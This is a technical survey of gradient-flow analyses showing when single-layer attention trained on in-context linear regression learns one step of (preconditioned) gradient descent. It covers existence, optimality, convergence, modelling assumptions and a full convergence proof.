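# Gradient-flow analysis of single-layer transformers: what training dynamics can prove about the learned algorithm

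## What a gradient-flow proof about a transformer claims

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps that reduce its error on training data. Gradient-flow analysis approximates these steps as continuous motion, described by a differential equation. The aim is to prove where the weights converge, and therefore what the network learns. For most networks, nobody can solve this equation, but researchers have found exactly where the weights converge for some very small transformers. With those weights, the transformer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

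Results like this are easy to overstate because "transformers learn gradient descent" can mean that weights implementing gradient descent exist, that no other weights perform better, or that training reaches those weights. Each claim needs its own proof, and the proofs came from different papers.

### Prompts, attention and loss

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. To make this precise, theorists use prompts of the form

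$$x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_N, y_N, x_{\text{query}}$$

where each input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and each label is $y_i = h(x_i)$ for a function $h$ that the prompt does not state. The model must predict $h(x_{\text{query}})$. In linear regression, the standard test case, $h(x) = w^\top x$, with a new hidden vector $w$ for every prompt. As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out, ordinary least squares already fits this description, since it takes in a dataset and returns predictions. The peculiar thing about a trained transformer is that its learning procedure is itself the product of training, over a whole distribution of prompts.

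A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. Here each example becomes one token, with $x_i$ stacked on top of $y_i$, and the last token holds $x_{\text{query}}$ with a zero where its label would go. Side by side they form a matrix:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_N & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An attention layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token $e_i$ by three trained matrices to get a query $W^Q e_i$, a key $W^K e_i$ and a value $W^V e_i$. (This "query" is a standard name and has nothing to do with $x_{\text{query}}$.) The inner product of token $j$'s query with token $i$'s key is a score for how much token $i$ should contribute to token $j$. The softmax function exponentiates token $j$'s scores and divides by their total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one. The layer then adds the weighted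 average of the values to token $j$, after multiplying it by a fourth matrix, the projection $W^P$:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + W^P \sum_i a_{ij}\, W^V e_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{kj})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W^K e_i)^\top (W^Q e_j)}{\rho}$$

with $\rho$ a fixed scaling factor. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores, $a_{ij} = s_{ij}$. The four matrices then matter only through two products, so theorists usually train the products directly: a merged key-query matrix $W^{KQ}$ in place of $(W^K)^\top W^Q$, and $W^{PV}$ in place of $W^P W^V$. With $\rho = N$ the whole layer is

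$$f(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N}$$

and the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ is the bottom-right entry of the result, the slot that held the zero.

Training needs a measure of error. The population loss is the average squared error over every prompt the data distribution can produce, as if training data were unlimited:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y} - w^\top x_{\text{query}})^2\right]$$

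where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. This is an idealisation, and a convenient one, because it removes any difference between training error and test error. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, recently solved the training dynamics of one linear attention layer with a finite set of training examples, where memorisation becomes possible. The earlier proofs assume it away.

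Gradient flow, finally, is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

Along a gradient-flow path, the loss changes at the rate $-\|\nabla L\|^2$, so it never rises, and the motion stops only where the gradient is zero. That point may be the lowest point of the loss or a saddle, from which the loss still falls in some direction.

### One gradient step inside one layer

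Take an ordinary linear model with weight vector $w$ and fit it to the examples in a prompt. Its squared-error loss is $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$. At $w = 0$ the gradient of that loss is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so a single step with learning rate $\eta$ lands on $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The updated model predicts

$$w_1^\top x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$$

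Now set the weights of the linear attention layer by hand:

$$W^{KQ} = \begin{pmatrix} I_d & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{PV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \eta \end{pmatrix}$$

The key-query matrix keeps only the inputs, so the score between example $i$ and the last token is $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}/N$. The other matrix keeps only the labels, so example $i$ contributes the value $\eta y_i$. The last token contributes nothing because its label slot holds a zero. Multiplying each value by its score and summing gives the bottom-right entry, $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which is the prediction above.

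A case with $d = 1$ shows the limits of this. Let the hidden rule be $y = 2x$, the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and the query 3. The layer outputs $\frac{\eta}{2}(2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6) = 15\eta$, so $\eta = 0.4$ gives the right answer, 6. But if both examples are $(1, 2)$, the same $\eta$ gives 2.4 instead of 6, because the layer takes only one gradient step and uses the same learning rate for every prompt.

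### Existence, optimality and convergence

The calculation proves that there are weights that make the layer run the algorithm. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave the original construction, in a slightly more general form, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Their version starts the linear model from any weight matrix $W_0$. Each layer applies a gradient step to the data by subtracting the change in the model's prediction from every label, so stacking more layers gives more steps. They also noted that the construction is not unique. For instance, doubling $W^{PV}$ and halving $W^{KQ}$ leaves the output unchanged.

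A linear attention layer was trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on random regression tasks with ten examples in ten dimensions. After correction for a free scaling factor, the trained matrices matched the construction closely enough to see by eye, and weights halfway between the trained and the constructed ones gave the same loss. The trained layer also degraded in the same way as gradient descent when the test inputs were rescaled. This is good evidence that training finds the construction, at least at that size and with those settings, but the only thing proved is that the construction exists.

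An optimality claim is stronger: the weights that run the algorithm also minimise the loss. Part of it is easy. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance (equal variance in every direction, no correlations), the entries of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians, and the labels carry no noise. Within the construction only $\eta$ is free, and the expected squared error works out to

$$d\left[\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{N}\right)\eta^2 - 2\eta + 1\right]$$

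which is smallest at $\eta = 1/(1 + \frac{d+1}{N})$. With ten examples in ten dimensions the best $\eta$ is about 0.48, and the layer still makes 52% of the error it would make by always answering zero. Least squares would solve the same prompts exactly. So "optimal" here means optimal for one layer of linear attention, which is a low bar.

The hard part is to show that no other setting of the matrices does better. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, did this for Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. They rewrote the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the linear predictor that the layer effectively uses and the ridge-regression solution (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which is the best possible predictor for this data. The layer cannot reach the ridge solution, because that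 would require inverting a matrix built from the inputs. But the data distribution stays the same when the inputs are rotated or the labels change sign, and they used these symmetries to replace the ridge solution with a fixed multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which changes the loss only by a constant. The layer can match this multiple exactly, so every global minimiser outputs the prediction of one gradient step. This rules out an equally good minimum that computes something else, which training could otherwise settle on.

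Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, treated inputs with unequal variances. If some directions of the input vary much more than others, they dominate the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and plain gradient descent makes poor progress in the rest. The remedy is preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the step by a fixed matrix that rescales the directions. Ahn and colleagues found a global minimiser that does this, and in closed form: where the input covariance has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d$, it multiplies direction $i$ by

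$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With many examples, this is close to $1/\lambda_i$, the inverse of the variance. With few examples, the second term shrinks the step, much as a regulariser would. Mahankali and colleagues obtained exactly the inverse covariance as the preconditioner, up to a learning rate, because they assumed a different distribution for the hidden vector $w$. The learned algorithm therefore depends on fine details of the training data.

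The algorithm at the minimum largely reflects what the layer can represent, and it depends less on the labels than one might expect. Mahankali and colleagues also proved a theorem for labels drawn from random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights. The minimiser still performed one step of gradient descent on a *linear* regression objective, because a single linear attention layer cannot exploit the extra structure.

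Optimality proofs can also mislead when the data has more structure. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts whose examples are short random sequences, with each state depending on the one before. The paper makes the loss convex by giving the layer more free parameters than it really has, then solves for the minimum in that larger space. Finding attention weights that achieve this minimum is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. A formula for the optimum of a relaxed problem may therefore describe something that no real layer can do.

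Neither existence nor optimality involves training at all. A convergence claim does: gradient flow, from stated starting weights, ends at the weights in question. The loss of a linear attention layer is not convex, since the prediction multiplies $W^{PV}$ by $W^{KQ}$, and the case $d = 1$ is enough to show what can go wrong. Write $u$ for the bottom-right entry of $W^{PV}$ and $v$ for the top-left entry of $W^{KQ}$, and start the other entries at zero, where by symmetry they remain. With $c = 1 + 2/N$, gradient flow on the noiseless problem is

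$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(1 - cuv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(1 - cuv)$$

Start at $u = v = 0.1$ and both weights grow until $uv = 1/c$, the best learning rate. Start at $u = v = 0$ and nothing ever moves. Start at $u = 0.1$, $v = -0.1$ and both weights shrink towards zero, so the flow runs into the saddle and stays there. The good weights exist in all three cases and minimise the loss in all three, and training reaches them in one. (Starts with $u = -v$ are rare, and a random start would almost surely avoid them.)

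This is why every convergence theorem comes with a condition on the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues proved convergence to a global minimum in any dimension under one such condition. Larger attention models have the same stationary point at zero. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses one where small starting weights put training close to that point, and the query and key matrices barely change throughout the first stage.

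Convergence can also fail for reasons unrelated to the starting point. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding which nodes of a network are linked by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers and suitable weights solves every graph in which the shortest path between any two connected nodes is at most $3^L$ steps. They also trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 nodes. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but almost always wrong on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though the longest path in those is exactly $3^2 = 9$ steps.

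Their analysis of the simplified model's training traces the failure to the data. Graphs within the $3^L$ limit push the weights towards the path-finding algorithm, while a large share of graphs beyond it pushes them towards the shortcut of guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the limit, standard transformers learned the algorithm too. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic alignment gap" for the general problem that an architecture may suit an algorithm perfectly while its trained weights do something else.

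### What a proof about training can add to inspection

An alternative to proving what a transformer learns is to train it and examine its internal computations. Mechanistic interpretability takes this approach, trying to reverse-engineer trained networks into circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Its large advantage is that it works on real models, but several explanations can fit the same network.

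Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough to list every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could often be interpreted in several ways. The researchers also tested two rival algorithms against the network's internal states by intervening on those states and checking the output, and both algorithms got a perfect score.

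A convergence proof gives a formula for the final weights, which determines the output on every possible prompt. This narrows down which algorithm the layer could have learned, but doesn't remove all ambiguity. Von Oswald and colleagues observe that one gradient step from zero is the same calculation as kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that averages the known labels, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one. Both descriptions of the trained layer are correct, and no experiment on its outputs could favour one over the other.

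The better argument for studying training is probably that the findings apply to more models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit analysis covers one model, and often one checkpoint of it, whereas an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces. They cite neurons that respond to a single class of image. These once looked promising for interpretation, but later work found that they harm performance and are left over from early training, which nobody could have learned from the finished network alone.

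Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect interpretability and the theory of training to support each other, with interpretability as the biology of deep learning and the theory of training as its physics. They compare exactly solvable training problems to the hydrogen atom, whose complete solution helped physicists think about systems they couldn't solve. How well the comparison fits one layer of linear attention depends on how much of a real transformer remains after the simplifications.

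## Choosing the simplified model, task and loss

Before proving anything about training, an analyst has to decide what to leave out of the model, task and loss. Each omission makes the differential equation easier to solve, but some also change the solution. The only real way to check is to train a fuller model and compare its behavior with the simplified one, which researchers have mostly done with small models on synthetic data.

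### What to remove from the layer

Without the softmax, the attention weights on the examples in a prompt no longer sum to a fixed total, and a few large scores can no longer concentrate nearly all the weight on a single token. This makes linear attention a poor model of tasks such as copying one word from earlier in a text.

For regression with long prompts the difference matters much less. Suppose the tokens $e$ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $S$, and token $e$ gets the score $e^\top q$ for some vector $q$. As the prompt grows, the softmax average of the tokens tends to

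$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e\, \exp(e^\top q)]}{\mathbb{E}[\exp(e^\top q)]} = S q$$

because exponential reweighting shifts the mean of a Gaussian by $Sq$ and does nothing else. Linear attention averages $e\,(e^\top q)$, which also tends to $Sq$. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) builds on this kind of agreement to carry the convergence argument for linear attention over to softmax attention, for in-context linear regression with long prompts and small initial weights. Short prompts remain a separate problem.

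A layer with merged key and query matrices can still represent the same functions if keys and queries have at least $d+1$ entries, which Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) assume in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. In *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, Li, Bai and Huang (2025) found that training the two matrices separately changed the learning dynamics but not the final performance.

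Bai and Huang merge them and also fix the value matrix at the identity. The prediction is then linear in the trained weights $\sigma$, and gradient flow becomes a linear equation,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = -A\sigma + b$$

where $A$ and $b$ come from the training data. This has an exact solution at every time and from every start. The price is visible in the one-dimensional example of the previous section. Fixing $u = 1$ there leaves $dv/dt = 1 - cv$, so $v$ grows at full speed from zero. The saddle has disappeared, along with any plateau it would cause. At the other extreme, with separate keys and queries, Zhang (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, reports exponentially many stationary points. Merging is therefore fairly safe for questions about where training ends and unsafe for questions about when an ability appears.

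Analysts also drop individual weights. The prediction is a single entry of the output, so it depends on $W^{PV}$ only through the bottom row. The zero in the last token's label slot also cancels the final column of $W^{KQ}$. Write the weights that remain as

$$(z^\top,\; u) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} V \\ Z^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

The one-step construction uses the number $u$ and the matrix $V$. The vector $z$ would let values depend on inputs, and $Z$ would let scores depend on labels. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett set $z$ and $Z$ to zero because both stay at zero under gradient flow on the population loss if they start there. This argument does not apply exactly to a finite dataset, which is not perfectly symmetric. Lu, Letey and colleagues keep $Z$ and drop only $z$, whose best value they expect to be near zero when no direction is special.

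Simplified models usually also omit multilayer perceptrons and normalisation. Analyses of deeper models often train one block at a time with the others frozen. Lu, Lu and Nowicki (2024), in *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning*, call this unrealistic and see no reason for it except mathematical convenience.

### Initial weights and the optimiser

The size of the initial weights decides whether training changes what the network responds to. In the one-dimensional example, the product $p = uv$ multiplies the data, and it obeys

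$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (u^2 + v^2)(1 - cp)$$

With ten examples per prompt, $c = 1.2$ and the target is $p = 0.83$. If training starts at $u = 10$, $v = 0$, it reaches the target when $v$ is about 0.08 and $u$ is 10.0003. The factor $u^2 + v^2$ barely changes, so the model behaves as if $u$ were a constant. If training starts at $u = v = 0.1$, both weights grow ninefold, and the speed of learning depends on how much the model has already learned.

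Large networks behave similarly. If the initial weights are large enough, a tiny relative change fits the data, and over such a short distance the output is almost linear in the weights:

$$f(E; \theta) \approx f(E; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(E; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The entries of $\nabla_\theta f(E;\theta_0)$ act as a fixed list of features set by the initial weights, and training only fits a coefficient to each. This is a kernel method, in which the change in the prediction for a new prompt is a weighted sum of that prompt's similarities to the training prompts, and the measure of similarity never changes. A proof in this regime can be correct and still leave out how a network finds useful features.

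Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analyse a case where the benefit of small weights is easy to see. Their hidden vectors $w$ vary in only $q$ of the $d$ directions, and the key and query matrices both start at $\alpha$ times the identity. For very long prompts, the key and query weight $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ follows

$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = \sigma_i\, u \lambda_i\, (1 - u\lambda_i^2)$$

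up to a rescaling of time, where $\sigma_i$ is the variance of $w$ in that direction. Training drives the coefficient $u\lambda_i^2$ to 1 in every direction that the tasks use, and in the others $\lambda_i$ never moves. With $q = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the unused directions end with a coefficient of about 0.00005, so the trained matrix is almost exactly a projection onto the directions that matter. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they end at 0.54, and the trained matrix reflects its starting point as well as the data.

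Small initial weights also slow training, because it starts near the saddle at zero. The escape time here is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{q}/\alpha$, so halving the initial weights roughly doubles it. A multiple of the identity is a convenient starting point because it already has the right eigenvectors, and training only has to change the eigenvalues.

Gradient flow removes the step size, the noise from small batches and any rescaling by the optimiser. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) adopts all the assumptions of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, but acknowledges that the learning rate, model size and number of heads also affect practical training. The end point seems fairly robust, since von Oswald and colleagues trained with Adam and still found the one-step construction.

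The path is less robust, and it sometimes determines the end point. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its language model DeepSeek-V4. They proved that gradient descent learns the heads of a linear attention layer one by one, while a simplified Muon learns them all together. They also trained convolutional networks on the same set of images, in which both a handwritten digit and the position of one bright pixel revealed the label. On test images where the two disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent mostly classified by the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly classified by the pixel. When several solutions fit the data, a gradient-flow theorem may therefore describe one that the practical optimiser does not reach. How far this applies to Adam is a separate question.

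### Symmetric and orthogonal data

Most proofs use Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. The best $V$ is then a multiple of the identity by symmetry, so a matrix equation reduces to an equation for one number.

Lu, Letey and colleagues point out that on symmetric data, an untrained layer with its matrix fixed at the identity should do well when the prompt is long. Success on such data is therefore weak evidence that the layer has learned anything about the inputs from training. Inputs with unequal variances make a better test, because the layer then has to learn something close to the inverse covariance. However, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that the trained layer performs poorly when the covariance changes between training and testing.

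Analyses of discrete tokens, such as words, usually assume that the token vectors are orthogonal, so that learning about one token does not affect the others and the equations separate. Lu, Lu and Nowicki describe a proof for nonlinear attention that depends on this assumption. But at most $d$ vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, and language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so their tokens must interfere with each other. An orthogonal model cannot show the effects of this interference.

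### Finite data: learning the rule or memorising the tasks

Lu, Letey and colleagues minimise the loss on a finite training set instead of the population loss, so memorisation becomes possible again. They draw $k$ task vectors once and build $n$ training prompts of $N$ examples each, picking one of the $k$ vectors at random for every prompt. Each label is a signal of variance 1 plus noise of variance $\rho$. The merged layer is linear in its weights, so a formula gives the weights that minimise the training error with a ridge penalty. They then compare the error on new task vectors with the error on fresh prompts from the old ones. A large gap means the layer relies on having seen the tasks before.

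Memorisation and generalisation both show up when the quantities grow together in a particular way. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, explains the rates:

- The prompt length $N$ has to grow in proportion to $d$, as in ordinary regression with $d$ unknowns.
- The number of tasks $k$ also has to grow in proportion to $d$, so that the training tasks represent the whole space of tasks.
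- The number of training prompts $n$ has to grow in proportion to $d^2$, because the layer has about $d^2$ free weights.

For $d = 100$, this means hundreds of examples per prompt, hundreds of tasks and tens of thousands of prompts.

The number of tasks produces a sharp transition. When $N/d$ and $n/d^2$ are both large and the labels carry no noise, the gap between new and old tasks tends to

$$\begin{cases} 1 - k/d & k < d \\ 0 & k > d \end{cases}$$

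Noise multiplies the first line by a constant. Geometrically, when there are $k < d$ training tasks, their vectors do not span the space, and a new random task has on average a fraction $1 - k/d$ of its squared length in the directions they leave out. With $k = d/2$, the layer fails to capture half the variance of the labels. Once the training tasks span the space, every new task is a linear combination of them. A predictor built on the assumption that every task comes from the training list would need a number of training tasks exponential in $d$ to do well on new ones.

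Having more than $d$ tasks is necessary but not sufficient. For long prompts, $k > d$, $n > d^2$ and a vanishing ridge penalty, the error on new tasks is

$$\rho + \frac{\rho\,(k/d)}{(k/d - 1)(n/d^2 - 1)}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the error is 0.03 when both ratios are 2, close to the noise floor of 0.01. When both are 1.1, the error is 1.11, which is worse than always predicting zero. The error diverges at $n = d^2$, where the layer has just enough weights to fit every training label, including the noise, and falls on either side. This is known as double descent, and a stronger ridge penalty flattens the peak.

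Longer prompts do not always help either. With fewer than $d$ tasks, at least $kd$ training prompts and no penalty, the error on new tasks grows without limit as the prompt length $N$ increases. The likely cause is that, in directions the training tasks don't cover, the layer receives only sampling noise, which shrinks as prompts get longer. Fitting this shrinking noise produces very large weights, which cause large errors when a new task uses those directions.

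Part of this derivation is heuristic, so the result rests partly on experiments. Lu, Letey and colleagues trained several transformers with Adam at $d = 20$, 40 and 80 and measured how the position of the peak grew with $d$, which theory predicts to be as $d^2$. The fitted exponents were 1.87 for linear attention with all its matrices, 2.13 and 2.08 for softmax transformers with two and three blocks, and only 1.66 for softmax attention alone. In the two-block model, the move from memorising to generalising happened somewhat below $k = d$. The predicted scalings therefore carry over to these models better than the exact thresholds do. All these models were trained on the same prompts thousands of times, whereas large language models are trained mostly on fresh text, and the researchers doubt that double descent would appear in that setting.

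Those formulas describe only the end of training. Bai and Huang track the whole of training for fixed sizes, with a different task in every training prompt. For $d = 10$ and $N = 100$, training on ten prompts leads to memorisation, with the training loss falling nearly to zero while the test loss rises. With a hundred prompts, the test loss falls steadily. Memorisation occurs because, with $Z = 0$, no weight decay and $P < d^2$ prompts, the loss has zero gradient along at least $d^2 - P$ directions in weight space, so training never changes the components of the initial weights in those directions. Li and colleagues describe the same change as a loss landscape that goes from many minima to a single one as the number of tasks grows.

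Counting tasks is a crude measure of diversity if the tasks resemble each other. Kwon and colleagues instead ask which directions the tasks occupy. They train on two families of task vectors, each confined to its own subspace, and the two subspaces share some directions. Together they span $q$ dimensions. For small initial weights, the time to leave the plateau, relative to training on a single family that fills all $q$ dimensions evenly, is about

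$$\frac{1 + s}{1 + \sqrt{s}}$$

where $s$ is the shared fraction of the $q$ directions. The best case is $s \approx 0.17$, which shortens the wait by about 17%. The layer learns the shared directions before the rest, and they raise $u$, which speeds up everything else. This calculation assumes a power-law relation between the two groups of weights, which the simulations support but nobody has proved.

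The speed-up comes from the shared directions having twice the variance of the others. "Diversity" may be the wrong word for this. The tasks enter the equations above only through their covariance, so a single Gaussian family with the same covariance would train just as fast.

After training on several task families, the optimal layer generalises to any task in their combined span, including mixtures that had zero probability in training. If the test subspace tilts out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the error for long prompts is $q \sin^2\theta$ plus the noise. A six-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture behaved the same way. The geometry is the same as in the transition at $k = d$.

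Kwon and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They take the task variance outside the span to zero before taking the prompt length to infinity. If they reversed the order, the optimal layer would learn every direction, even those that rarely appear in the tasks. The practical question is how small the task variance along a direction can be before prompts of realistic length are too short to reveal it.

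### Gradient flow from arbitrary starting weights

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved convergence from a particular balanced start. Lu, Lu and Nowicki asked what happens from everywhere else, with $z$ and $Z$ still at zero. Their main tool is a quantity that gradient flow conserves:

$$u^2 - \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}^2 = C$$

The starting weights fix $C$, and training stays on the surface that $C$ defines. Each surface contains exactly two minima, which differ only in the signs of $u$ and $V$. All the saddles have $u = 0$, which is impossible if $C > 0$, so a start with a large enough $u$ always leads to a global minimum. If $C \le 0$ there are saddles, but the starts that converge to them have zero volume, like the line $u = -v$ in the one-dimensional example. The result gives no general bound on how long training might stay near a saddle. It also depends on gradient flow, because an optimiser that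 moves every weight by equal steps, as Adam roughly does early in training, would not conserve $C$.

The "almost every start" claim is also limited, because setting $z$ and $Z$ to exactly zero is itself an exceptional choice among all possible starting weights. Lu, Lu and Nowicki derived the equations with every weight included, but analysed them only for $d = 1$. In that case the dropped weights can solve the task on their own. The layer scores examples by their labels and uses their inputs as values, which gives the same product $x_i y_i$. This adds a second pair of global minima and new saddles where both mechanisms are partly active, but every attractor is still a global minimum. In higher dimensions the swapped mechanism can supply only a rank-one matrix, so the $d = 1$ analysis cannot carry over unchanged, and the full system remains unanalysed.

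Results for larger models leave similar gaps. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) treats attention with so many heads that a probability distribution can describe them. It assumes that the flow converges and proves that, under certain nondegeneracy conditions, the limit is a global minimum, even when the initial loss is high. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) reduces a deep model to two trained numbers. One stays bounded from any starting values, but the convergence proof requires suitable starting values for both.

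The table lists the assumptions behind the main results on a single layer.

| Work | Attention and trained weights | Data and loss | Start and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) | Linear, merged key-query | Gaussian inputs, noiseless linear labels, population loss | Balanced start with $z = Z = 0$, gradient flow |
| Lu, Lu and Nowicki (2024) | Linear, merged key-query; all relevant weights only for $d = 1$ | Gaussian inputs, noiseless linear labels, population loss | Almost any start, with $z = Z = 0$ if $d > 1$; gradient flow |
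| Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) | Linear, all weights combined into one matrix, $z = 0$ | Equal-variance Gaussian inputs, noisy labels, finite tasks and prompts that grow with $d$ | No training path, exact ridge solution |
| Zhang (2025) | Linear, merged or separate key and query | In-context linear regression, population loss | Small start, gradient flow |
| *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) | Softmax | In-context linear regression, very long prompts | Small start, gradient flow |
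| Kwon and colleagues (2026) | Linear, separate key and query | Equal-variance Gaussian inputs, tasks in a few directions, population loss, very long prompts | Small multiple of the identity, gradient flow; assumed power law for the speed-up |
| Bai and Huang (2026) | Linear, merged key-query, fixed value matrix | Equal-variance Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, finite prompts, weight decay | Any start, gradient flow |

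## A complete proof for linear attention on linear regression

Most later convergence results for attention build on a theorem by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, whose proof is short enough to follow in full. Ahn and colleagues concurrently found the best weights for the same linear attention layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) points out that they did not prove that training reaches those weights.

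### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Each prompt has its own task vector $w$, whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. The $N$ example inputs $x_i$ and the query are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and positive definite covariance $\Lambda$, so the inputs vary in every direction. The labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$ have no noise.

Training starts from

$$W^{PV}(0) = \sigma\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{KQ}(0) = \sigma\begin{pmatrix} P & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

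where $\sigma > 0$ sets the scale and $P$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose squared entries sum to 1. One way to get such a $P$ is to fill a matrix $M$ with random numbers and rescale $MM^\top$. In the notation of the previous section, the start has $u = \sigma$, $V = \sigma P$ and $z = Z = 0$.

Now define

$$\Gamma = \left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I$$

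where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. Let $\|\Gamma\|$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$, and let $\|\cdot\|_F$ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The theorem states that if $\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|\sqrt{d} < 2$, gradient flow converges to a global minimum of the loss, with

$$u \to \|\Gamma^{-1}\|_F^{1/2}, \qquad V \to \|\Gamma^{-1}\|_F^{-1/2}\,\Gamma^{-1}$$

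For $\Lambda = I$, $d = 20$ and $N = 40$, the condition allows any $\sigma$ up to 0.54.

Only the product $uV$ affects the prediction, and it tends to $\Gamma^{-1}$. On a new prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer therefore outputs

$$\hat{y} = g^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} x_{\text{query}}, \qquad g = \frac{y_1 x_1 + \cdots + y_M x_M}{M}$$

Here $g$ is a plain gradient step from zero, so the layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, with the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues found. When $\Lambda = I$, the preconditioner only multiplies the step by the best learning rate from the first section, so the trained weights differ only in scale from the weights that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand.

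### From the prediction to two coupled equations

The proof begins by rewriting the prediction. With every relevant weight included, it is

$$\hat{y} = \begin{pmatrix} z^\top & u \end{pmatrix} \frac{EE^\top}{N} \begin{pmatrix} V \\ Z^\top \end{pmatrix} x_{\text{query}}$$

Every term contains one weight from the value side ($z$ or $u$) and one from the key-query side ($V$ or $Z$). If $\theta$ stacks all $(d+1)^2$ of these weights into one vector, then $\hat{y} = \theta^\top H \theta$, where $H$ depends only on the prompt:

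$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x_{\text{query}} \\ x_{\text{query}}^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix} \otimes \frac{EE^\top}{N}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left matrix by that entry times the whole right matrix. The left matrix has eigenvalues $\|x_{\text{query}}\|$ and $-\|x_{\text{query}}\|$, so $H$ has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and the prediction is not convex in the weights.

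The loss is not convex either. Flipping the signs of $u$ and $V$ together doesn't change any prediction, so the minima come in pairs. At the midpoint of each pair, $u$ and $V$ are zero and the layer always predicts zero, which is worse than either minimum. A convex function cannot rise between two minima. Convergence theorems for convex problems therefore don't apply, and the proof has to follow the path of gradient flow from the chosen initialization.

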